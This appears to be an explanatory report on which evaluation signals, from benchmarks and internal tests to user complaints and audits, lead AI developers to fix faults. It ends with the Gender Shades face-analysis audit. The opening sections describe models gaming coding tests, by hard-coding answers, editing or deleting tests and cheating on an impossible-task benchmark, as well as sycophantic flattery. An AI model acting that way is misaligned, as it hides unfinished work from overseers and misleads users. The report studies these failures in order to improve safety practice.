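# Which evaluation signals lead AI developers to improve safety: public benchmarks, internal findings or user reports

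## What are the signals, and what does it mean for one to drive a change?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often behave in ways their developers did not intend. Developers learn of these faults from published test scores, their own tests, people they hire to attack a model, users, and occasionally accidents. Only some of this evidence leads to a repair or a postponed release. Companies publish little about how they make these decisions, which makes it hard to trace which kind of evidence most often leads to safety improvements. The terms therefore need careful definition first.

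Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model that Anthropic released in February 2025, had a fault that several kinds of evidence could have exposed. After repeatedly failing a set of tests, which are short programs that compare code's output with the right answer, the model would sometimes write code that just returned the expected answers, or alter the tests to match its code. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking: during reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a score for each attempt, the model had found a way to score well without doing the task. User testing missed the fault because it seldom appeared in normal use. Anthropic's automated classifiers, which search transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, detected it during training, and the company made partial fixes before launch.

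Outsiders could also detect this behaviour, through user reports and public benchmarks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer's complaint that a coding assistant had "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug, and introduces a public benchmark for the problem. It alters the tests in two established coding benchmarks so that each contradicts the written task and a model can pass only by cheating. The paper notes that researchers typically cannot tell a shortcut from a real solution on an ordinary coding benchmark, so a company that watched only those scores could have missed the fault. The new benchmark appeared in October 2025, eight months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet went on sale.

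### Six kinds of signal

A *signal* is evidence about how a model behaves that reaches people who can change the model. The table gives the usual properties of six kinds of signal. The speeds are rough, and exceptions are easy to find.

| Signal | Who produces it | How fast it arrives | How specific it is | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public benchmark**: a published, standardised set of test items and a scoring rule, for comparing models | Academics, companies, non-profit groups | Months to build, hours or days to run | A score per model or category, with little about causes | Everyone |
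| **Internal evaluation**: a test that a developer builds and runs on its own models, whether or not it publishes the result | The developer's staff | Hours or days, often during training | High, since staff can read the transcripts and rerun the test | Staff, sometimes executives and the board |
| **Red-teaming**: deliberate attempts to make a model behave badly, in order to find faults | Staff or hired outsiders | Days or weeks, mostly before release | High for the single attack, low for how common the fault is | The developer and its contractors; the public may get a summary |
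| **User feedback**: ratings, complaints and usage patterns | People who use the product | Within hours of release | Low for ratings, higher for written complaints | The developer, and everyone when users post in public |
| **Qualitative report**: a described observation without a score | A tester, employee or user | At once | Varies; often vivid about the symptom and vague about the cause | Whoever the observer tells |
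| **Incident**: an event in which a system caused harm, or acted without permission, outside a test's intended limits | Nobody on purpose; victims, staff or journalists report it | After the event, sometimes long after | High on what happened, lower on why | The developer or the victim first, often the public later |

A single release can generate most of these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a GPT-4o update withdrawn for sycophancy (pleasing the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest), describes the checks that a ChatGPT model went through before launch. Staff ran it on fixed sets of maths, coding and chat problems. Experts talked to it, which the company informally called "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran safety tests, with red-teaming for the most capable models, and then an A/B test, in which a small group of users got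 the new version and the company compared the results with those for the old one. The safety tests that were *launch-blocking*, meaning that a bad result could by itself stop a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress.

User ratings show the largest gap between how quickly a signal arrives and how specific it is. A thumbs-down reaches the company moments after the bad answer but carries almost no information about what was wrong with it. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a practitioner who works on legal documents says that a rating alone does not show which of several possible failures occurred. A classifier hit on a training transcript is at the other extreme of specificity, because an engineer can open the transcript and read the offending line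 of code.

Internal evaluations are also the signal that outsiders see least. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies rarely share them or open them to outside scrutiny. Inside the company, though, an internal finding can have a fixed route to the people who control a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports the models' tests and safeguards, describes one such route. One team tested for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, a second team wrote a critique of it, and both documents went to the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided which level of safeguards each model needed.

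Public benchmarks and internal evaluations differ more in who has access to them than in what they test. By May 2025, Anthropic was already giving its models coding tasks that a hidden bug or missing component made unsolvable. Zhong and colleagues published a similar idea five months later, and one of the three researchers, Nicholas Carlini, worked at Anthropic.

### Changes that count

A company can respond to a signal by repairing its current model, retraining that model or its successor, delaying or withholding a release, adding a new test, or adopting a new rule or process. Anthropic responded to the test-gaming in several of these ways. It launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with partial fixes. For the Claude 4 models, three months later, it changed its training environments to make cheating harder, adjusted the reward, trained human reviewers to recognise hacks, and wrote new tests that it ran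 throughout training. An example of a new rule is OpenAI's May 2025 commitment to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for stopping a launch, even where the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement.

Of these responses, a fix that works counts most. A new test doesn't make a model safer until someone acts on the result, and outsiders can seldom check whether a company follows a rule it has announced.

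### Trigger, yardstick and justification

The same measurement can play different roles in a change. A *trigger* is the signal that first caused an organisation to act, and without it the organisation would not have acted when it did. A *yardstick* is a measurement people use after the decision to act, to track the problem or check the fix. A *justification* is a measurement a company cites to defend or advertise a decision it made for other reasons.

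In the Claude case, the classifier hits on training transcripts look like the trigger. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that hard-coding, or writing the expected answers straight into the code, had fallen by an average of 67% in Opus 4 and 69% in Sonnet 4 compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those figures are yardsticks, because Anthropic already knew of the fault when it designed the tests. Zhong and colleagues' ImpossibleBench, a later yardstick that came mostly from outside the company, found that newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fits Anthropic's claim. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of impossible tasks, so the fault was not limited to Anthropic's models.

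Justifications are harder to spot because they look just like yardsticks in writing. One benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. If a company has already decided on a launch and then picks its best scores for the announcement, those scores did not cause the launch. A count of how often companies mention benchmarks will therefore include yardsticks and justifications as well as triggers, and will probably overstate their influence.

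A test that measures a known fault can later prompt a new fix. Anthropic's new cheating tests could have done this, because the company ran them during Claude 4 training as an early warning system.

### How to recognise a trigger

It is fair to call a signal the trigger of a change only if the signal came before the decision, the people who made the decision knew about it, and without it the change would not have happened when it did.

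Dates often settle whether the first condition is met. ImpossibleBench, at least in its published form, came too late to have caused anything Anthropic did in February or May 2025. Checking the second condition requires internal messages or a company's own account. Anthropic gives a short account for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saying that after detecting the behaviour, it studied it and partly fixed it before launch.

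The third condition concerns something that did not happen, so outsiders can rarely check it. They would need to know what else the company had heard, which fixes it was already working on, and what it would have done given another month. The case is fairly good for the February fixes, because user testing had found nothing. It is less clear for the May changes. By then the model had been available to customers for three months, and Anthropic explains its new tests by tendencies "observed in Claude Sonnet 3.7" without saying who observed them. Complaints from programmers may have made the work a higher priority, but the published facts fit equally well with the company having planned all of it in February.

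Sometimes two signals arrive together and either would have been enough to make the company act. It makes sense to credit them jointly, because together they plainly caused the change, even though on a strict reading neither did, since the company would have acted without it. The word "then" in the definition also matters. A competent company would probably find many of its faults eventually, but a signal that brings a repair forward by six months still makes a difference to everyone who uses the product in those months.

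### Disclosure bias

There appears to be no dataset that counts AI safety changes by their trigger. Counting the cases that companies and outsiders have made public can give the wrong answer, even if the analyst identifies the trigger correctly in every case, because companies do not disclose changes at random.

Some invented numbers show how badly it can go. Suppose that in one year internal findings start 200 repairs and outside reports start 20. A company has little reason to announce a fault that nobody outside has noticed, so say it discloses 5% of the first group, which makes 10. Outside reporters tend to publish, or to want credit, so say 90% of the second group comes out, which makes 18. A reader of the public record now sees 18 repairs that began outside and 10 that began inside, and concludes that outside reports matter nearly twice as much. In this imaginary industry internal findings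 in fact started ten times as many repairs. The ratio on the record is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the disclosure rates:

$$\frac{\text{internal repairs on record}}{\text{outside repairs on record}} = \frac{200}{20} \times \frac{0.05}{0.90} \approx 0.56$$

Internal findings can lead to more repairs than outside signals and still account for fewer of the repairs that become public. If they lead to ten times as many, this happens whenever an outside-led repair is more than ten times as likely to become public as an internal one.

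Software security offers a real case of the same kind. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2024), the notes for an August release of the Chrome browser, announced 38 security fixes and itemised 20 (one of them added later), all from outside reporters. It covered Google's own work in a single sentence about "a wide range of fixes". In March 2026, Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) itemised all 26 fixes in that release, including two for bugs Google had found itself. In June, SecurityWeek's *Chrome 149 Update Patches 28 Vulnerabilities* counted 27 of 28 fixes with the label "reported by Google". The following month, Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) described a policy of publicly disclosing every security bug that reaches Chrome's stable version, whoever found it.

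Google was already listing its own finds in March, when there were two, so franker disclosure may not explain the whole swing. Google was also finding more bugs. It had used language models to search Chrome's code, and it fixed 1,072 security bugs across two versions, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Both ratios in the formula may therefore have changed, and their effects can't be separated using the release notes alone.

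Even the present policy leaves a gap. It covers bugs that reach the stable version, so it would seem to exclude the more than 20 vulnerabilities that Google blocked before they reached production in May 2026. Similarly, a developer that corrects a language model halfway through training has made a real repair but has no released version to issue a notice about.

The bias can also favour internal findings. A company may prefer to credit its own classifiers for a change rather than a run of embarrassing complaints, and a system card is a natural place to do so.

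### How far each kind of evidence goes

Very little of the available evidence bears on the third condition, what would have happened otherwise, and that gives a rough order of trust.

Before-and-after studies with a comparison group come first. Researchers measure some products, publish the results, and later measure them again alongside similar products they had not named the first time. The change in the unnamed group is an estimate of how much the named products would have changed anyway. But outsiders can run such a study only on a signal they control, which excludes nearly everything that happens inside a company.

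Company post-mortems come next. A good one gives dates and records who knew what when the company made its decision. OpenAI even concedes in its post-mortem that its decision to launch was wrong. But companies tend to write post-mortems about failures that the public has already noticed. These are therefore cases in which internal checks missed something or were overruled, so a reader who generalised from them would underestimate how well internal checks work.

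System cards also cover less publicized cases and give figures for them, though the company chooses what to include and outsiders can seldom rerun the tests. The figures can also be wrong. Anthropic first reported that a simple instruction against hard-coding reduced Opus 4's cheating rate on its impossible tasks to 5%. To its credit, it later published a correction to 19%. The corrected card still describes the reduction as more than ninefold, but the table above that text now shows a fall from 51% to 19%, which is less than threefold.

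Interviews can cover decisions that no document records, but they show only what people believe influenced a decision, or are willing to say did. Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers, whom they found mainly through their own contacts and social media, and they warn that interviewees like to appear competent. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed nineteen people, but most of them build products on other companies' models and do not train their own.

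Press accounts rank last as evidence of cause, though they are useful for dates and events. SecurityWeek's count of 27 relies on Google's own labels, and SecurityWeek described the use of AI only as the likely explanation for the surge in Chrome bugs. Google's post the following month confirmed that explanation. A press account based on leaked minutes of the meeting where a company made its decision would rank higher.

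## What do people who build and test AI systems say they act on?

The most direct way to learn which signals lead to changes is to ask the people who make those changes. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, asked researchers and product and policy staff in the United States how they used benchmark scores. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied teams at Microsoft adding language models to their products, and van der Maden and colleagues asked similar questions of people at organisations ranging from startups to Fortune 500 companies. Li and colleagues questioned people who write safety benchmarks. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, asked developers who build on other people's models how they deal with failures. Some years before ChatGPT, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues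 (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, asked product teams how they found and fixed unfair behaviour.

| Study | When | Interviews | Survey responses | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | Published 2018 | 35 | 267 | Interviews: 25 product teams at 10 major companies |
| Hardy and colleagues | September 2024 | 19 | None | 8 researchers, 8 product staff, 3 policy staff |
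| Nahar and colleagues | Published October 2024 | 26 | 332, of which 182 covered language models | Microsoft engineers, managers and data scientists |
| van der Maden and colleagues | February to May 2025 | 19 | None | People building products, mostly on other companies' models |
| Gao and colleagues | Published 2025 | 16 | 86 | Developers who reuse existing models |
| Li and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | 5 | None | Safety-benchmark developers, four of them then in industry |

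### Public benchmarks as a filter

Product staff told Hardy and colleagues that they use benchmarks to compare models, and that bad scores count for more than good ones. A research scientist said that when a score drops between versions, his team looks for the cause, sometimes finds a mistake or an overly aggressive change, and hurries to substitute another checkpoint (a saved version of the model) before the release. The score seems to trigger the substitution, since the team acts after seeing it and would presumably release the worse version otherwise. The same scientist gets nervous when colleagues call a model ready to launch because of a benchmark. A software developer said he had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of one, only make minor changes to code.

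It makes sense that bad scores should matter more than good ones. If a model does worse on the same test than it did last week, the cause is probably something the team has changed since then, which leaves only a few things to check. A high score shows only that the model can handle the items in the test, and users will ask for other things. One senior engineer compared a benchmark to body weight, which is worth tracking in one person from week to week but is a poor way to compare two people.

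Hardy and colleagues count both public and in-house tests as benchmarks, though. The research scientist's example is the study's clearest case of a score changing a release, and it probably involved an in-house test. He developed benchmarks for safety-relevant features and said public ones did not suit his work because his company defines safety through its own policy.

The researchers in the sample had a simpler use for scores, which academics need to publish. One team lead said that a paper won't be accepted if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. Policy staff had the most difficulty with scores, because they want to know how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. One said that comparing two models is feasible but assessing a model's actual risk is much harder, because a test differs from how people will use the model.

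Hardy and colleagues also coded their transcripts by topic. They marked 10 passages in which a benchmark result led directly to a decision, 14 in which it influenced one and 2 in which it had no influence. These counts do not necessarily contradict the developer who had never seen a benchmark decide a launch, because one person can account for several passages and only 3 passages concerned a decision about whether to use a model for a particular purpose.

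Even people who write safety benchmarks do not seem to rely on published ones. Industry participants told Li and colleagues that companies need safety evaluations for consequential decisions, and that for these they use red-teaming, logs of what users did, and user feedback. The evaluations they described did not include published benchmarks. One participant had put his own benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and presented it at a conference, but he still did not know whether any model developer used it.

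One participant had planned to keep improving his benchmark but lost the incentive when he saw no sign that anyone had adopted it. Published benchmarks get worse with age because developers may train on the questions, deliberately or not, and harmful content appears on new subjects the test doesn't cover (one participant mentioned bad advice about weight-loss drugs). Only one of the five participants regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it, and he estimated an expiry date for every dataset he released.

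The same lack of knowledge limits what Li and colleagues can show. An author who hears nothing back can't tell whether companies ignored the benchmark or fixed a fault because of it.

Public scores help companies at an early stage, when they are choosing which model to buy access to. Some of van der Maden and colleagues' participants used leaderboards, which rank models by score, to shorten their list of candidates. None of the participants ran a comprehensive public benchmark suite to evaluate a product in use, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his purposes. Gao and colleagues found that developers often did too little about safety when choosing a model, even though they were generally well aware of how AI systems fail. Safety evidence should be easiest to act on at this stage, because the team can pick a different model.

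Teams would often struggle to check a published score before relying on it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed roughly 102,000 reported results covering 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Almost all entries (96.5%) lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

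### People as the main measuring instrument

When van der Maden and colleagues asked how people evaluate their products, 17 of the 19 described collecting user feedback, 15 described working with experts, 13 described automated tests and 12 described informal "vibe checks". The experts included lawyers who checked legal answers and red-teamers who looked for questions the system could not reasonably handle. Some participants could describe their vibe checks as little more than a gut feeling, but a designer building a writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters, judged whether each reply sounded like a real person, and recorded a score out of ten in a spreadsheet.

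Informal testing can directly change a design. One data scientist showed colleagues a flawed prototype so they would see the errors and immediately start thinking about the safeguards they would need.

Microsoft's teams depended on human judgement too. In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said their testing involved manual effort. (Van der Maden and colleagues restate this as the share of testing effort that is manual, which is a much stronger claim.) About half had tried using one language model to grade another's output. Interviewees liked the time it saved, but some found the grades inconsistent, so teams had people check them.

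At Microsoft, people's observations most clearly influence release decisions through staged releases. Every team interviewed gave a new feature to a small group of users first and expanded the group only after watching how the feature behaved. One interviewee learned from the first group that a feature was buggy and "not good". Another team worked with early-access customers who told it which scenarios they had tried and which had failed. Such reports are useful because they identify the task, so an engineer can repeat it and see the failure.

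The figures 17, 15, 13 and 12 count the people who described each method. Nobody counted the changes that followed, so the figures don't rank the methods by influence. A team could read user comments every morning and still rewrite a prompt only when an automated test fails.

The two research groups also disagree about this manual work. Nahar and colleagues treat it mostly as a burden that teams are trying to reduce. Van der Maden and colleagues think it is necessary because nobody can fully specify in advance what a good answer from these systems looks like. The second view seems right for finding faults, since a person who plays with a product can notice a problem that nobody thought to write a test for. Informal checks are less reliable for measuring quality, because a tester's standards can drift between sessions. Neither study compared how the resulting products performed, so the two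 studies don't settle the disagreement.

### What a thumbs-down leaves out

Many products let users click thumbs up or thumbs down beneath an answer. Six of van der Maden and colleagues' participants questioned the value of such simple signals. The main reason, which the legal practitioner gave, is that users click the same thumbs down whatever went wrong.

Nahar and colleagues also found two practical problems. Very few users click to give feedback, and privacy rules at Microsoft stop engineers from reading what the model wrote for commercial customers. A team can therefore know that somebody disliked an answer without being able to see it.

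A rating can also be wrong about whether there is a fault. A researcher who works on voice systems for cars had people think aloud while they tried a prototype. Sometimes the model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff saw a bug, but the user was delighted and believed the system had done just what they wanted. If asked to rate the response, that user would probably have given it a thumbs up. This weakness is more serious for safety because a flattering or confidently wrong answer can easily please the user.

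Ratings are more useful for detecting a change than for explaining it. Suppose a product collects 1,000 ratings a day, and thumbs-down clicks rise from 100 to 130 after an update. That rise is about twice the typical chance difference between two such days, so the team has reason to worry, as long as the same sorts of people are still clicking. But the team can't tell from the count whether the extra 30 clicks came from one new fault or ten.

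To recover the missing detail, some teams add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction, which helps only with faults they have anticipated. Almost all the Microsoft interviewees used a measure of whether customers saw a feature, tried it and kept the result, and some tracked how often the model apologised. In the survey, 58.1% of respondents had tried new usage measures. Such measures can reveal answers that people discard, but are much less likely to reveal a harmful answer that somebody keeps.

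### Complaints and bad press

A written complaint usually gives more information than a click, and teams were learning of faults from complaints well before chatbots became common. Holstein and colleagues asked people to recall specific times they had found unfair behaviour in products such as image captioners, search engines and tutoring systems. Interviewees often said they learned of serious problems only from customer complaints or, worse, from the news. One software engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online."

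Interviewees contrasted this with security, where their teams looked for problems in advance. That suggests waiting for complaints was partly a choice about where to spend effort. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, and 36% said it gave fairness none.

Teams could find these faults with internal tests designed to detect them. One team discovered that its image captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses. A team member credited a well-constructed test set for the discovery, and the team traced the fault to an imbalance in its training data.

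Bad press is prominent partly because of how Holstein and colleagues recruited interviewees. They searched for news stories about biased products and contacted the teams responsible, as well as contacts at more than 30 companies. Teams whose products had drawn bad press would naturally remember it. The survey offers a partial check because it was distributed through contacts and social media. In it, 51% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after deployment. This supports the general picture of late discovery but does not show who found the problems.

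A complaint did not always lead to a fix, either. A manager who worked on a translation system said that showing colleagues a hundred examples of the same fault would make it much easier to get them to accept the problem and solve it. In a case like that, the complaint starts the process, but collecting many examples may be just as necessary to get the fault fixed.

Complaints still play this role in products built on language models. A team at Microsoft heard that a feature's safety filter was blocking harmless requests, and an interviewee recalled that a heavy user had complained about it online. Ten of the 26 people Nahar and colleagues interviewed described bugs that had reached the live product. One said a model would occasionally print its entire hidden instructions.

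Sometimes the team understood a complaint but still had trouble acting on it. The developer who credited a test set with exposing the mislabelled doctors also told Holstein and colleagues that many customers had complained that a system recognised celebrities from some countries but regularly misidentified those from others. The obvious remedy was to add more pictures of the misidentified celebrities, but nobody on the team knew what they looked like.

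### The results-actionability gap

Van der Maden and colleagues coined the term *results-actionability gap* for when a team has evaluation results but can't turn them into improvements. Seventeen of their 19 participants had experienced it.

In a made-up example, a company builds a chatbot that answers employees' questions about its policies. When a question comes in, a search program retrieves a few relevant passages from the company's documents. It adds them and some standing instructions to the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model writes an answer. An employee asks how much parental leave she can take. The chatbot answers twelve weeks, but the correct answer is sixteen.

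The employee sees the same wrong answer whether the fault lies in the retrieval step, the prompt or the model. If the search returned last year's policy and the model repeated it accurately, somebody needs to clean up the document collection. If the search found the right page, the prompt may have lacked an instruction to rely on the documents over what the model learned in training. If the search and the prompt were both fine and the model misread the page, the company can try another model or add a check on the answers, but it can't retrain a model that it rents.

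A score doesn't necessarily help a team find a fault. One of the teams in the study measured "groundedness", the degree to which an answer rests on the retrieved documents. In the parental-leave example, an answer that faithfully repeats last year's policy would pass that test. An engineer could learn more by giving the model the correct page and asking again. If the answer is now sixteen weeks, the search probably caused the error. That works for one answer, but a product may handle hundreds of thousands of questions, and its parts affect each other. A data scientist described faults that came from a combination of six components, each harmless by itself. His team had to develop a separate set of tests to find the cause.

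Descriptions in words can be just as hard to use. A young Black woman told the makers of a training chatbot that it seemed patronising, which they had not noticed. They agreed that they should address this, but they could not tell from her remark whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

Van der Maden and colleagues use the same name for a further difficulty that seems to be a different problem. A researcher asked colleagues what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, and the best answer she got was that they would monitor trends. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody replied. Another participant said that when findings arrive late in development, everyone decides to launch and deal with the fault later, and then nobody invests in fixing it. Unlike the chatbot team in the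 example, which doesn't know what to change, these teams hadn't agreed to change anything, and a more precise diagnosis would not have made them do so.

The paper recommends three practices, drawn from related work and from participants who seemed to cope better. The first is to plan the evaluation while designing the product. For each component, the team writes down how it is most likely to fail, how they would notice and what they could adjust. One participant's team listed the outcomes it wanted to avoid, turned them into requirements and tied every test to a requirement, so the team could tell from a failed test what had broken. The second practice is to keep a running record of what the team observed and changed, discuss it in a short weekly meeting, and ask experts to explain why an answer is wrong, not just mark it wrong. The third is to make one change at a time and measure its effect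 before making the next.

Changing one component at a time takes few tests, but it can miss the kind of fault the data scientist described. Six components with two settings each make $2^6 = 64$ combinations. A team that starts from its present setup and changes each component in turn will try only six of the other 63. If the fault disappears only when two components change together, the team won't find the repair this way. Van der Maden and colleagues did not test any of their recommendations. They base them on reports from some participants who worked like this and thought it helped, including one team that reported saving weeks.

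### Who these studies leave out

The wish to look competent can bias the answers in all six studies, so the unflattering ones are more believable. An interviewee who wants to impress has little reason to volunteer that he works by gut feeling, and someone who writes safety benchmarks gains nothing by saying that companies evaluate safety without them. Enthusiasm for custom tests deserves more suspicion, because one of the people who told Hardy and colleagues that public benchmarks were deficient was building custom ones for industry.

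The samples are also small and mixed. Li and colleagues' finding about industry practice rests on four people at most, and Hardy and colleagues' eight product staff include a nurse and a venture capitalist. Nahar and colleagues' survey is larger, but fewer than 3% of the 12,878 people they emailed responded. Many recipients may have had nothing to report, because the researchers could not identify who at Microsoft worked on language models and so wrote to anyone who had contributed to a code repository that used one. Even so, people with strong views about testing were probably more likely to answer.

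Most of the interviews focused on usual practice, which is a poor way to find out what prompts a repair. An interviewee can truthfully say that the team looks at user feedback, benchmarks and logs without knowing which of them prompted the last one. Holstein and colleagues, whose study is the oldest of the six, asked about specific episodes and then about how the team decided what to do, which at least gives interviewees a chance to put events in order.

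*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) notes that existing interview studies of AI-based software predate the shift to agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A fault in an agent's work could have begun at any of those steps, so the results-actionability gap may well be wider for agents.

None of the six studies set out to interview the people who train the most capable models and decide when to release them. A few may be in the samples anyway, since Hardy and colleagues and Li and colleagues do not name their participants' employers. This gap matters most for the finding that 17 of 19 people had trouble acting on their results, because most of them worked with a model they could not change. A company that trains its own model can read the training transcripts and change the training, as Anthropic did when Claude gamed its tests, so it should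 less often find that it has nothing to adjust. It may still fail to act on its results because nobody with the authority to delay a launch wants to.

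## When do public scores lead AI developers to change their systems?

People who write safety benchmarks seldom learn whether a company has acted on their scores. In one exception, researchers tested three companies' face-analysis software, published the results with the companies named, and tested the software again after new versions came out. Although this happened years before ChatGPT, it is probably still the best-documented case of a public score leading to a fix.

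### The Gender Shades audit

In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Each program guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female, and other developers could build it into their own products. None of the companies listed their program's accuracy on a standard test in the documentation.

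The standard tests would have revealed little about darker-skinned women because they included so few of them. In IJB-A, one collection of faces, they made up 4.4% of the people. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined which of six skin types each person had, and the researchers grouped the types into lighter and darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

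Overall, the programs were wrong about 6% to 12% of the time, which a company might well have considered good enough to sell. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM, while no program's error rate exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs could have explained some of this gap, so the researchers looked separately at South Africa, where the pictures were good and skin types varied most. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and made no other mistakes.

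The researchers followed a practice from software security, where someone who finds a flaw usually warns the vendor privately before publishing it. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three companies the paper with the companies' names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results, naming the companies, on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented the paper at an academic conference on 24 February.

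All three companies released new versions. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190. The count appears to start from the private notice, which would put IBM's release on the day before the conference. Ruchir Puri, a chief scientist at IBM, said he "responded pretty much right away", according to Valley News.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition firm. Between the two audits, the researchers did not give the photographs to any company or release them publicly. The table gives the error rates.

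| Company | Named in the first audit | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4% |

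Microsoft and Face++ had nearly eliminated the fault. IBM had halved its error rate for darker-skinned women, but its program still misclassified about one in six of them.

### Did the audit cause the repairs?

IBM and Microsoft released new versions after the Gender Shades score, and both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced them, so they knew about the score. Face++ seemed the least responsive of the three, but the researchers looked only at English-language company posts and American media, so they would have missed anything the company told the Chinese press.

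It is much harder to know what the companies would have done without the audit. Amazon and Kairos are meant to serve as the comparison, since the audit had not named them. Their 2018 error rates for darker-skinned women fall within the range of the named companies' 2017 rates. If Amazon and Kairos also had similar error rates in 2017, then they hardly improved, and the audit caused most of the improvement at the three named companies.

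But nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. The quantity of interest is the difference between two changes:

$$\text{effect of the audit} = \text{fall in error at named companies} - \text{fall in error at unnamed companies}$$

The re-test gives only the first of these changes, but the second is unlikely to be large enough to cancel it. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 points, the smallest fall among the named companies. To have improved as much, Amazon must have started at about 49%, barely better than random guessing. To match the 30.4-point fall at Face++, it must have started at about 62%. A program that labelled most of these women as men could have an error rate that high, but it would be far worse than anything the researchers found in 2017. The conclusion is less certain for Kairos, which could have matched IBM's improvement from a starting point of about 40%.

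The choice of companies complicates this further. The first audit covered three companies, chosen partly for their market share. Raji and Buolamwini added Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the audit, and Amazon because police were using its software. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and may have improved in response, which would make the audit look less effective than it was. Amazon, by contrast, may have been less willing than most companies to respond to criticism, since Valley News describes it as "aggressively taking aim" at Buolamwini's methods. A comparison with Amazon would then make the audit look too effective.

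Seven months also passed between the first test and the private notice. If a company improved its program in the autumn of 2017, that improvement would appear in the re-test as an effect of the audit. IBM's quick response may reflect urgency, or IBM might already have had a better version nearly ready.

The improvement went mostly to the people the audit had identified. Error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men. This is weaker evidence of a targeted repair than it appears, because the programs already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so any general improvement would have produced a similar pattern.

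The audit probably led IBM and Microsoft to make repairs sooner than they otherwise would have. The size and speed of the changes would otherwise be quite a coincidence, and both companies referred to the audit. The re-test cannot show whether private notice alone would have been enough, because when the companies learned of the fault in December, they also learned that publication was coming. An experiment with hospitals in Wisconsin comes closer to separating the effects of private notice and publication.

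### Why this score was easy to act on

Raji and Buolamwini attribute much of the audit's effect to naming several competitors at once, because if one company fixes its product, the others will look worse by comparison and feel pressure to do the same. This is plausible. Microsoft's and Face++'s releases came only a day apart, which fits this explanation but could also be a coincidence. The study can't show that auditing one company would have achieved less, because it treated all three companies the same way.

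I think the precision of the result mattered at least as much.

This score, unlike a thumbs-down, showed which group of people was affected and pointed to a remedy. The companies trained their own models, so they could collect more photographs of darker-skinned women. IBM and Microsoft both emphasised training data when they described their updates, but neither published enough detail for outsiders to tell how much the new data contributed.

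The repair also helped sales, or at least did not hurt them, because overall error rates fell at all three companies and customers got a better product. But many safety repairs to language models, such as delaying a release or making the model refuse more requests, may drive customers to a competitor. The harm from a bad public score would have to outweigh that loss.

Even this successful repair was narrow, because a company could do well on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark and still sell software that misidentified people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

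A developer's response to an audit could also cause harm. IBM responded to the audit partly by building a more varied dataset of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to be included in a face-recognition dataset. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) sets out five ethical concerns about auditing this technology and warns that auditors can worsen the harms they study.

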